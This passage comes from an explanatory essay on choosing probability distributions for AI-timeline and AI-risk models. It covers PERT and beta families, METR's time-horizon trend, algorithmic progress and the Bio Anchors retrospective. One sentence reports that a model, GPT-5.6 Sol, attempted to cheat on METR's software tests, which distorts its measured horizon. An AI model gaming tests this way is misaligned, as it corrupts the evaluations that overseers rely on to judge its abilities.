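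For the successor model, Lifland checked the reduction in a way that resembles good elicitation practice. He estimated how hard doublings would be at different time horizons without knowing what his answers would imply for the formula, then compared them with the model's curve. He found that the curve accelerated too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He and his colleagues tried other formulas but found none that fitted better and was about as simple. They kept the original, with a median reduction of 8% instead of 10%, and ruled out one of 30% partly because it fitted past data poorly.

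The critique changed the forecast, mostly through the correction of an error in the code. The simulation had overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, and fixing this moved the median about nine months later. With the earlier revisions included, the simpler method's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

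titotal was right that using a fixed 10% hid an important uncertainty, but the reply was also right that uncertain judgments can still be worth modeling, since people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. That makes it more important to give each influential judgment a distribution, because readers will assume that a wide output range covers the uncertainty in all of them.

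### Revising the percentiles in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the parameter values in the successor model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It runs a Monte Carlo simulation over the parameters and correlates some of them. For example, the parameters that control how fast AI improves at coding are correlated with those that control how fast it improves at choosing research directions. These correlations help explain why runs with an early superhuman coder also tend to have a faster takeoff afterwards.

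The modelers then reviewed and revised the results, much as a SHELF facilitator would ask an expert to do. With Lifland's parameters, the median arrival was in late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and data shortages. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution on both sides, with a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no arrival by 2050.

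Using Lifland's revised forecast as an input raises the same problem as the compute requirement. His percentiles are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the start of 2026. A lognormal through the outer two has a median of 9.4 years, which falls in 2035 instead of his 2032. A three-term metalog on the logarithm of the waiting time is feasible and matches all three percentiles.

The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) offers three ways to estimate when AI will fully automate coding, and each author assigns a weight to each method. The authors therefore no longer have to express disagreement about which evidence to use through the percentiles of a single input.

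The reduction per doubling remained influential in the December 2025 version of the model, the AI Futures Model. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing it could move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Few teams could carefully elicit distributions for all 33 of the model's parameters, but doing so is worthwhile for a single parameter that can move the date by two decades.

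## Choosing distributions for fractions and other bounded inputs

Some inputs have limits at both ends by definition. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do lies between 0 and 1, and so does the probability that one step of an argument holds. The share of past AI progress that came from better software is also between 0 and 1, as long as software and hardware both pushed progress forward. A lognormal has no upper limit, so one with a median of 0.5 and a 90th percentile of 0.9 puts 6.5% of its draws above 1.

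Values outside an expert's minimum and maximum are usually possible, unlike values outside a fraction's bounds of 0 and 1. For example, an expert might guess that AI will be able to do at least 0.1 and at most 0.9 of research tasks by 2030. A share of 0.95 would surprise this expert, but the definition of a share allows it. The modeler has to decide whether 0.1 and 0.9 are limits or percentiles, because the simplest distribution families treat them as limits.

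### The triangular and PERT distributions

Both of these families take a minimum a, a most likely value m (the mode) and a maximum b. The triangular density rises in a straight line from zero at a to its peak at m, then falls in a straight line to zero at b. Its mean is (a + m + b)/3, and the chance of exceeding a value x above the mode is

(b − x)² / ((b − a)(b − m)).

The PERT distribution replaces the straight lines with a smooth curve. Its density is proportional to

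(x − a)^(α−1) × (b − x)^(β−1),

where α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a). The mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, so the mode counts four times as much as either end.

If the expert's most likely share is 0.3, the triangular distribution gives a chance of 0.2²/(0.8 × 0.6), or 8.3%, that the share exceeds 0.7. The PERT distribution, with α = 2 and β = 4, gives a chance of 1.6%.

| | Triangular | PERT |
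|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Chance of exceeding 0.7 | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| 99th percentile | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The means are fairly close, but the triangular distribution makes it five times as likely that AI can do at least 70% of the tasks, which matters if something important happens in the model at that point. The expert's three numbers give no reason to prefer either distribution's estimate.

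### Where the weight of four came from

PERT began as a way to schedule the development of the Polaris missile. In January 1958 the Navy set up a team with the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the missile maker Lockheed to track a program that might involve more than 5,000 events. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes the team's method, in which engineers estimated an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic time for each activity. Perhaps one in a hundred similar activities would need the pessimistic time.

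The team wanted the mean time for each activity. It didn't use the most likely time because delays seemed more common than early finishes. Instead, it assumed that each time followed a beta distribution with its peak at the most likely time and a standard deviation of one-sixth of the range, a rough rule for distributions with a single peak. These assumptions determine the mean, but finding it requires solving a cubic equation for every activity. The team therefore solved five cases and approximated them with a straight line, which gives the mean as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum time, m is the most likely time and b is the maximum. If m is a quarter of the way from a to b, for example, the exact mean is 0.323 of the way and the formula gives 0.333.

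The formula puts the mean one-third of the way from the mode to the midpoint of the range. The U.S. Navy team considered one-tenth, one-quarter and one-half, but decided that one-third "seems reasonable". It admitted that it had chosen the beta distribution by intuition because it had no data, and it made the ratio adjustable in the computer program so that it could be corrected with experience.

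A modeler can vary the weight too. With a weight of k on the mode, the mean is (a + km + b)/(k + 2), and k replaces the 4 in the formulas for α and β. For the share of research tasks this gives:

| Weight on the mode | Mean | Chance of exceeding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 5.8% |
| 4 (PERT) | 0.37 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.13% |

The weight expresses how much the expert trusts the most likely value, which is a strange thing to take from a missile program.

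### Objections to PERT and the replies

Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) published the PERT method for a wider audience in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. So many analysts asked where the formulas came from that Charles Clark, one of the paper's four co-authors, answered them in a letter, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (Clark, 1962). Grubbs (1962) objected in *Attempts to Validate Certain PERT Statistics* that the formulas for the mean and the variance both hold only under rather restrictive conditions.

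Herrerías Pleguezuelo, García Pérez and Cruz Rambaud show in *The Parameters of the Classical PERT. An Assessment of Its Success* that, with a weight of 4 on the mode, the standard deviation is exactly one-sixth of the range only if the mode lies about 15% or 85% of the way along it. Keeping the standard deviation at one-sixth for other modes requires a weight between 2.9 and 6, depending on the mode. In the example, where the mode is a quarter of the way along the range, the weight would be 4.9 and the chance of exceeding 0.7 would fall to 0.9%.

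The same three authors also defend the classical weight. They find that only a weight of 4 lets the distribution have both the one-sixth standard deviation and the same kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) as a normal distribution. This weight also sits in the middle of the possible cases, which keeps the total error low over many activities. Kamburowski (1997) offers three more justifications based on kurtosis. An earlier reply to critics, *A Note on PERT Assumptions*, points out that the formulas also follow from a different set of assumptions.

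These replies show that 4 is a sensible compromise if one accepts the beta and the one-sixth rule, but they give no reason to think that beliefs about automation have that shape. Other principles lead to other shapes. For example, the maximum entropy method in *Another Look at the PERT Assumptions* produces a normal distribution cut off at the bounds.

PERT's choice of distribution family seems to do little harm when it is used for its original purpose, estimating average project durations. In *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique*, Roos and den Hertog (2021) calculated the longest average duration a project could have if each activity's range and mean were fixed but the shape of its distribution could vary. When activity times could deviate by up to 15%, this worst case exceeded PERT's answer by less than 1% on average and always by less than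 3%. That is reassuring for average durations with narrow ranges, but it may not hold for a share that could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, which is a very wide range, or for the chance of crossing a threshold, which depends on the tail.

A more practical problem is that the PERT formula treats the pessimistic time as an absolute maximum, while the Navy's engineers gave a time with a 1% chance of being exceeded. If the expert on research tasks means 0.9 in the same sense, the 99th percentile should be 0.9, but in the PERT distribution it is 0.72. People also find extremes hard to judge. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* recommends three-point formulas with inputs that people can judge more reliably, and reports that these formulas estimate the mean and variance of a beta distribution far more accurately than PERT's do.

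### Recording successes and failures with a beta

A beta distribution on the natural range from 0 to 1 has the density

x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β makes it narrower.

When the input is a success rate, a modeler who has seen some trials can set the beta's parameters by counting successes and failures. The modeler starts with a uniform distribution, which is a beta with α = β = 1, then adds 1 to α for each success and 1 to β for each failure. If an AI system completes 18 of 20 research tasks, the result is a beta with parameters 19 and 3. Its mean is 0.86, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.73 and 0.96. A modeler without data can express confidence in a guess the same way, for example by giving it the weight of ten trials.

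This works only if the tested tasks resemble a random sample of the tasks in the model. Twenty coding problems with clear answers are poor evidence about the share of all research that AI can do. If several tasks are nearly identical, the effective number of trials is smaller than 20.

The starting distribution matters most when every trial has the same result. If the system completes all 20 tasks, the uniform start gives a beta with parameters 21 and 1, and so a 2% chance that the true success rate exceeds 0.999. Jeffreys's general rule starts from a beta with both parameters at 1/2, whose density rises towards 0 and 1. After the same 20 successes, it gives a 16% chance. Twenty trials are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.99 from one of 0.999, so these probabilities depend almost entirely on the starting distribution.

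A beta can also represent an expert's range without treating the ends as limits. Suppose the expert is 90% confident that the share of research tasks lies between 0.1 and 0.9, with 0.3 as the most likely value. The beta that matches these estimates has α of about 1.4 and β of about 2.0. It gives a 14% chance that the share exceeds 0.7, compared with 1.6% for a PERT distribution with 0.1 and 0.9 as its limits. If the expert is only 80% confident, the only beta that fits is the uniform distribution, which has no peak and so can't reflect the expert's most likely value.

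### Errors in the odds

The odds of a fraction f are f/(1 − f), so a share of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. In a logit-normal distribution, the logarithm of the odds follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To simulate it, the modeler draws z from a standard normal and calculates

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ + σz))).

The result always lies strictly between 0 and 1. This family suits an expert who says "0.99, give or take a factor of three in the odds". The odds then range from 33 to 297, so the share ranges from 0.971 to 0.997. If the expert means an 80% interval, μ is ln 99, or 4.60, and σ is ln 3/1.28, or 0.86. "0.99, give or take 0.01" would describe the same belief badly, because it allows a share of exactly 1 and goes no lower than 0.98.

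A logit-normal can have two peaks when the uncertainty is large. If it is centred on 0.5, this happens once σ exceeds about 1.41. An expert who gives a median of 0.5 and an 80% interval from 0.1 to 0.9 implies a σ of 1.71, which puts the peaks near 0.08 and 0.92, outside that interval. This shape would suit someone who expects AI to automate either almost all of the work or almost none of it. The uniform distribution from 0 to 1 would better suit someone who just doesn't know, because it has the same 80% interval and no peaks.

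### Why values near 0 and 1 need care

In many models, the tasks that AI can't do hold up everything else. If AI does its share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

| Share automated | Share left to people | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Raising the fraction of work that is automated from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the work ten times as fast if automated tasks take no time. If AI does those tasks only 30 times as fast as people, the same change raises the overall speed-up only from 23 to 29, because the automated tasks then take up most of the total time.

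The speed-up 1/(1 − f) equals 1 plus the odds. A logit-normal distribution over the share is therefore the same as a lognormal distribution over the speed-up minus 1, which is a natural choice for a quantity that might be 30 or 300. With the expert's 0.99 and a factor of three, the median speed-up is 100 and the mean is about 144. Replacing the distribution with its mean share, 0.986, would give a speed-up of 71.

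The choice of family matters again in this region. A beta with the same 10th and 90th percentiles as that logit-normal gives a 1.5% chance of a speed-up above 1,000, about four times the logit-normal's 0.35%. For any beta, the mean speed-up is (α + β − 1)/(β − 1) if β is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The beta that followed 20 successes in 20 trials has β = 1, so its mean speed-up is infinite and the average in a simulation would never converge. A PERT distribution with a maximum of 0.9 errs in the other direction by ruling out any speed-up above 10. When a model depends on the fraction that remains, it's better to ask the expert directly how much work people will still have to do, and to express the uncertainty as a factor.

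Values near 0 cause the same trouble when the model divides by the fraction. Forethought assumes that software's share of AI progress is 0.5, so three years of overall progress require six years' worth of software progress. They would require 12 years' worth if the share were 0.25, and 60 if it were 0.05.

### The beta and PERT in a model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses both families to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of attack. Its models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on the step before.

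Murray and colleagues chose a beta distribution on the range from 0 to 1 for the step probabilities, because it can take many shapes, can't produce a value outside that range and is the usual choice for success rates. For the number of attackers and other quantities without a natural maximum, they chose the PERT distribution. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for a ransomware attack. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. Murray and colleagues treated the best guess as the mode and the limits as a pair of percentiles, then searched by computer for the PERT minimum and maximum that fit. This avoids treating a plausible range as a hard limit, although the fitted PERT still has a maximum. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), leaves lognormal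 and gamma distributions for quantities to later versions.

To save time, they didn't ask the experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. This is less risky than it sounds, because the models depend on each step's probability of success, not its probability of failure. Raising one step's probability from 0.85 to 1 increases the chance of a successful attack by at most 18%, though three such steps could together increase it by 63%. By contrast, raising a step's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the whole attack ten times as likely.

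The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be only because probabilities cannot exceed 1. An expert who answers 0.95 expects five times as many failures as one who answers 0.99, although their answers differ by only 0.04.

When a model multiplies probabilities, the spread of each distribution can matter less than the dependence between them. If the steps' uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so a beta and a triangular distribution with the same mean give the same expected chance of success. But if two step probabilities are each uniform between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25 when they are independent and 0.33 when they are always equal. The cyberattack models keep some of this dependence by drawing all the inputs in a run from the same expert, so a run can reflect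 one expert's belief that attackers are skilled at several steps. Before refining the shape of each distribution in any argument with several uncertain steps, the modeler should ask whether one mistaken belief could make all the steps' probabilities too high or too low together.

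## Turning a historical trend into an input distribution

For a growth rate, a modeler often has measurements to work from instead of an expert's percentiles. The usual method is to plot past values on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line and extend it. Statistical software also reports an interval for the slope, and many modelers use that interval as the input distribution. It is usually too narrow, because four things about a trend are uncertain:

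- Slope error: with few or noisy measurements, the fitted line may be steeper or shallower than the true one.
- Scatter: individual AI systems lie above or below even the true line.
- Choice of data: a different starting year, set of tasks or measure of progress would give a different slope.
- A change in the trend: growth may speed up or slow down, however well someone measured the past rate.

### What a regression interval covers

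Take METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The fitted line is

log₂ h = a + bt + e,

where h is a system's horizon, t is its release date in days, b is the number of doublings per day and e is the scatter. The doubling time is 1/b. If the scatter has a standard deviation of s doublings, the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average release date. More systems, or a longer period between the first and the last, make the slope more certain.

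Suppose eleven systems came out at 100-day intervals, the fitted doubling time is 131 days, and s is 0.5 doublings (a factor of 1.4). The standard error is about 6% of the slope. With eleven points, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, which gives doubling times from 115 to 153 days.

That interval covers slope error only. To predict the horizon of a new system released on date t, the modeler needs a prediction interval, with the standard error

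s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where n is the number of systems. The 1 under the square root represents the new system's own scatter, and without it the formula describes the uncertainty of the line. One year after the last release in the example, the line is uncertain by a factor of 2.0 either way and a new system's horizon by a factor of 2.8. After five years the factors are 5.8 and 6.8. Scatter therefore matters for next year's systems, but slope error dominates a distant forecast.

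Both formulas assume that the line stays straight and that the errors of different systems are independent. The errors in METR's data are not independent, because every system attempts many of the same tasks, so an error in one task's length can distort several systems' horizons at once.

### What bootstrapping covers

Bootstrapping avoids some of these assumptions. It draws items from the original data with replacement to build a new data set of the same size, so some items appear more than once and others not at all, and then refits the line. Repeating this thousands of times gives the spread of the slopes.

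The interval reflects only the variation in what the computer redraws. METR redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, so its interval shows how much the slope might differ if METR had drawn other tasks of the same kinds. METR doesn't redraw the AI systems, so the interval doesn't show how much the slope depends on which systems happened to come out. To simulate the next system's horizon, a modeler also has to add scatter around the line, for example by drawing one of the past deviations from it.

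A bootstrap can't draw anything outside the original sample. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Resampling the 31 tasks can't show how AI would do on other kinds of long tasks.

### METR's three doubling times

METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its old and new suites. The ranges in brackets are bootstrap intervals, which METR did not give for every estimate.

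| Systems released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for systems before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's new estimate for the period since 2023 has an interval, 107 to 161 days, so it is the obvious choice for an input. If those bounds are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, a lognormal distribution fitted to them has a median of 131 days, which matches METR's estimate, and a standard deviation of 0.104 on the natural log scale.

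The other two estimates are almost impossible under this distribution, which gives about a 1 in 12,000 chance of a doubling time of 89 days or less and about a 1 in 18,000 chance of 196 days or more. A simulation with this input would practically never sample a rate that METR reports for a slightly longer or shorter period. These probabilities aren't tests of statistical significance, because the three estimates share data.

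The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, the old suite's doubling time of 165 days lies just outside the new suite's interval. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

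No starting year is neutral. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may be weaker outside fields such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A trend fitted from 2019 averages the slower and faster rates. The trend since 2024 is more relevant if the faster rate lasts, but it rests on fewer systems and may include a one-time gain from the new method.

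### Building a wider input

One way to include the choice of period is to treat the three estimates as equally likely. The standard deviation of their natural logarithms is 0.325. If the slope error is independent of the choice of period, the variances add, and the total standard deviation is √(0.325² + 0.104²), or 0.34. About 90% of the variance comes from the choice of period, which METR's interval leaves out.

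Ten doublings would take the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from METR's January estimate of 320 minutes to about 5,500 hours, or 2.7 years of full-time work. The table shows how long that would take with each lognormal:

| Input | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of under 3 years | Chance of over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's interval | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | 4.1 years | 4% | below 0.1% |
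| Interval and choice of period | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 5.6 years | 30% | 17% |

The wider input does not change the median, but it makes a fast outcome seven times as likely. Equal weights are a judgment, and putting half the weight on the trend since 2024 and a quarter on each of the others produces a median of about 3.3 years.

Each run of the simulation should draw one doubling time and keep it for all ten doublings, because a run should represent one possible value for the trend's speed, and that value doesn't change every few months. If a run draws a new doubling time for each doubling, fast and slow draws mostly cancel, and the total has a relative spread of about 11%, almost as narrow as with METR's interval alone.

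### Corrections and later measurements

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it estimated the horizons. The method had penalized steep curves when fitting success rates to task lengths, which inflated the horizons of the strongest systems. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling. If the correction grew steadily from zero for early-2023 systems to 20% for the latest, it would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 137, which is well inside the original interval.

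Other reasonable choices change individual horizons more. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but excluding publicly available tasks cuts this to just over 7. Noise in the human completion times might cause frontier horizons to be overstated by anywhere from zero to well over half.

Errors like these affect the slope less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for the uncertainty in human completion times, including failed attempts. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of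 2.3 shifts every forecast date by about five months, however far ahead it is.

The exception is an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would understate how long those tasks take a typical person. This could change the doubling time, and the published data aren't enough to test whether stronger people were timed on the harder tasks.

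The newest systems are also the hardest to measure, and points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be a statistical artifact. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol is even less certain. It is 11.3 hours or more than 270 depending on how METR scores the model's attempts to cheat, and METR considers neither figure reliable (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR also says in the title of its November 2026 update that capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

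A modeler who refits the line should therefore give imprecise points less weight. The regression should treat Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" as a lower bound, because entering it as exactly 16 hours would bias the slope downwards.

A more basic doubt is whether the horizon measures the right thing. One of its main developers thinks many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support (METR, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, presents data on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their own research. In these data, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. The data cover only four months at one company, but the tasks are closer to what many forecasts are about. If the model's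 threshold concerns real research, the modeler should include some doubt about whether the benchmark's growth rate applies to that work.

### Allowing for a change in the trend

Past data cannot directly show whether the trend will continue, and there is now some evidence of a change. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Cotra discusses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the findings: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research but says this share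 is very uncertain.

If time horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from 89 days to 47, and ten doublings would take 1.3 years. The 89 days comes from the trend since 2024, which should be the baseline because it covers most of the same period. Even the wider input above gives only about a 0.1% chance of doublings that fast. It covers disagreement about the past rate but barely allows for a future change in that rate.

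There are good reasons not to use 47 days as the new median. The estimate comes from one company and from tasks that are easy to check. METR says the index may exaggerate the real improvement and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. It also says that automating more research could make its figure too low. Outsiders can't judge for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so the forecast depends heavily on whether it does.

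A better method is to model the change explicitly. Each run draws a current doubling time, whether and when the rate changes, and the factor by which it changes. The time-horizon trend has had one apparent change in about seven years, which gives a rough idea of how often changes happen. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 3.6 years is 1 − e^(−3.6/7), or 40%. A single past event is a weak basis for this number, and changes may now be more frequent if AI is doing much of the research.

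Suppose the change comes after five of the ten doublings. The total then falls from 3.6 years to 2.7 if the rate doubles, and rises to 5.4 if the rate halves. A slowdown therefore lengthens the total more than a speedup by the same factor shortens it.

The modeler should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. The 89-day and 196-day estimates differ partly because the rate changed in 2024. A model that includes future changes in the rate should take its starting rate mainly from recent data and use the older record to judge how often and how much it changes.

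### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is harder to turn into an input because studies measure different things under that name. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates from several fields. The yearly gains below are calculated from the doubling times, except in the last row, where the study gives the gain.

| What improved | Period | Doubling time | Gain per year |
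|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train image recognition to a fixed score | 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Compute needed to train translation systems | Shorter periods | 4 and 6 months | 8x and 4x |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2012 to 2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) |
| Cost of running language models of equal performance | Since November 2021 | 3.6 months | 10x |
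| Algorithms of all kinds on large data sets, median | Several decades | 34 months | 1.28x |

The third row, an estimate by Epoch AI, is the closest match to the input used in the threshold model, and its range is a 95% interval. Over five years, a doubling time of 14 months gives a 20-fold gain, and a doubling time of 5 months gives a 4,100-fold gain. This input alone adds 2.3 orders of magnitude to the spread of effective compute.

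A lognormal through 5 and 14 months gives only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of a value as low as the 3.6 months in the next row. Widening the distribution to include both would be the wrong remedy here, unlike with METR's three periods. The running cost fell partly because hardware became cheaper and companies accepted lower profit margins, so a model that already has an input for the price of hardware would count the hardware savings twice.

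The training estimate has the opposite problem: it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have in particular domains. Forethought settles on about 6 months for both training and running, halfway between 8 months and about 4.

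The level of performance also matters. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 forecast, later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Progress is slower on easy tasks because researchers have already found most of the savings. It is faster at the frontier, which determines when a new ability arrives.

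Before choosing a range, the modeler should write down what the input multiplies. If it multiplies training compute, the evidence should be about training, with a separate allowance for later improvements. The distribution should reflect differences between definitions of the input only when the modeler doesn't know which definition fits the model.

### Why dividing two estimates gives heavy tails

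Some inputs come from dividing one trend by another. For example, researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, by dividing the growth rate of software by that of effort.

Forethought does this for algorithms in general. Algorithmic efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%, so r is around 4. (Because r counts doublings, the exact calculation is ln 1.28/ln 1.07, or 3.6.) Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

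Errors in the denominator are more dangerous than errors in the numerator. With software growth fixed at 28% a year, r would be 8 if effort actually grew by 3.5% a year, and 40 if it grew by 0.7%. Suppose a modeler represents the growth of effort by a normal distribution with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 3%. Then r has an 11% chance of exceeding 8, a 0.8% chance of exceeding 40 and a 0.06% chance of exceeding 400. It also has a 1% chance of being negative.

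The tail falls off slowly because r exceeds a large value x only when the growth of effort is between zero and 0.28/x. The normal density is almost constant over such a short range, so the probability is roughly proportional to 1/x. As a result, r has no finite mean.

A lognormal for the growth of effort, with a median of 7% and a similar relative spread, gives a 5% chance that r exceeds 8 and about a 1 in 100 million chance that it exceeds 40. The modeler has to decide whether effort might not have grown at all. If it clearly grew, a lognormal is the natural choice for both growth rates, and their ratio, r, is then also lognormal. If the data can't rule out zero growth, they barely constrain how large r might be, and the upper limit has to come from other evidence.

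The usual estimates of r have narrower intervals than this example. Epoch AI's median estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. A lognormal fitted to those percentiles gives an 84% chance that r exceeds 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. But Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. If the five fields are a fair sample of the values r might take in a new field, a lognormal fitted to them has a 90% range from 0.6 to 3.6, and the chance that r exceeds 1 falls to 76%.

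In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI criticized the data behind such estimates, including their own. They had measured research effort on language models by counting published papers in the field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Similarly, measuring effort by one company's staff and computing power misses academic research. If academic effort grew more slowly than the company's, the true denominator is smaller and r is larger.

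In their alternative estimate, a small change in the inputs would move r past 1. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, effort grew at 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is 0.96. Across the interval of 5 to 14 months per doubling of software efficiency, r ranges from 1.4 down to 0.5, even if effort is measured without error.

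The critics also questioned the model. If experiments need computing power and its supply stops growing, extra AI researchers add only to labour, which makes up a third of research input. Under one standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, this divides r by three and puts all of their estimates below 1. The statistical interval for r excludes this uncertainty because it is calculated assuming the model is correct.

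### What Cotra and Davidson got wrong about growth

Cotra's 2020 forecast is the clearest test so far of how well modelers choose growth inputs. Her main source on algorithmic progress was a study of six image-recognition systems, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. An informal summary of older work on six other fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers had worked directly on improving those benchmarks but could not yet do the same for the compute needed to train a transformative system. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

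In Epoch AI's later data, the gain was about 200% a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months, compared with the roughly 30% a year that Cotra and Davidson expected. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. Starting from 2020, growth of 12 orders of magnitude would take until 2050 at the original rate and until 2031 at the updated one.

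*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Its own figures for effective compute growth are 3.6-fold expected and 10.7-fold observed, and with these, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. If expected growth is 2.5-fold and observed growth is 12-fold, algorithms account for about half, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest. In Davidson's model, Crox's new growth rates alone moved the predicted date of full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A higher estimate of what AI could already automate then moved it to around 2030.

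Cotra's model used single values for these rates and put nearly all of its uncertainty into the compute requirement. When a reader of the 2020 draft suggested a broad distribution for algorithmic progress, she agreed that proper modeling would include one and that "this uncertainty would be pretty wide". According to the retrospective, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research later called the model overconfident for the same reason. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

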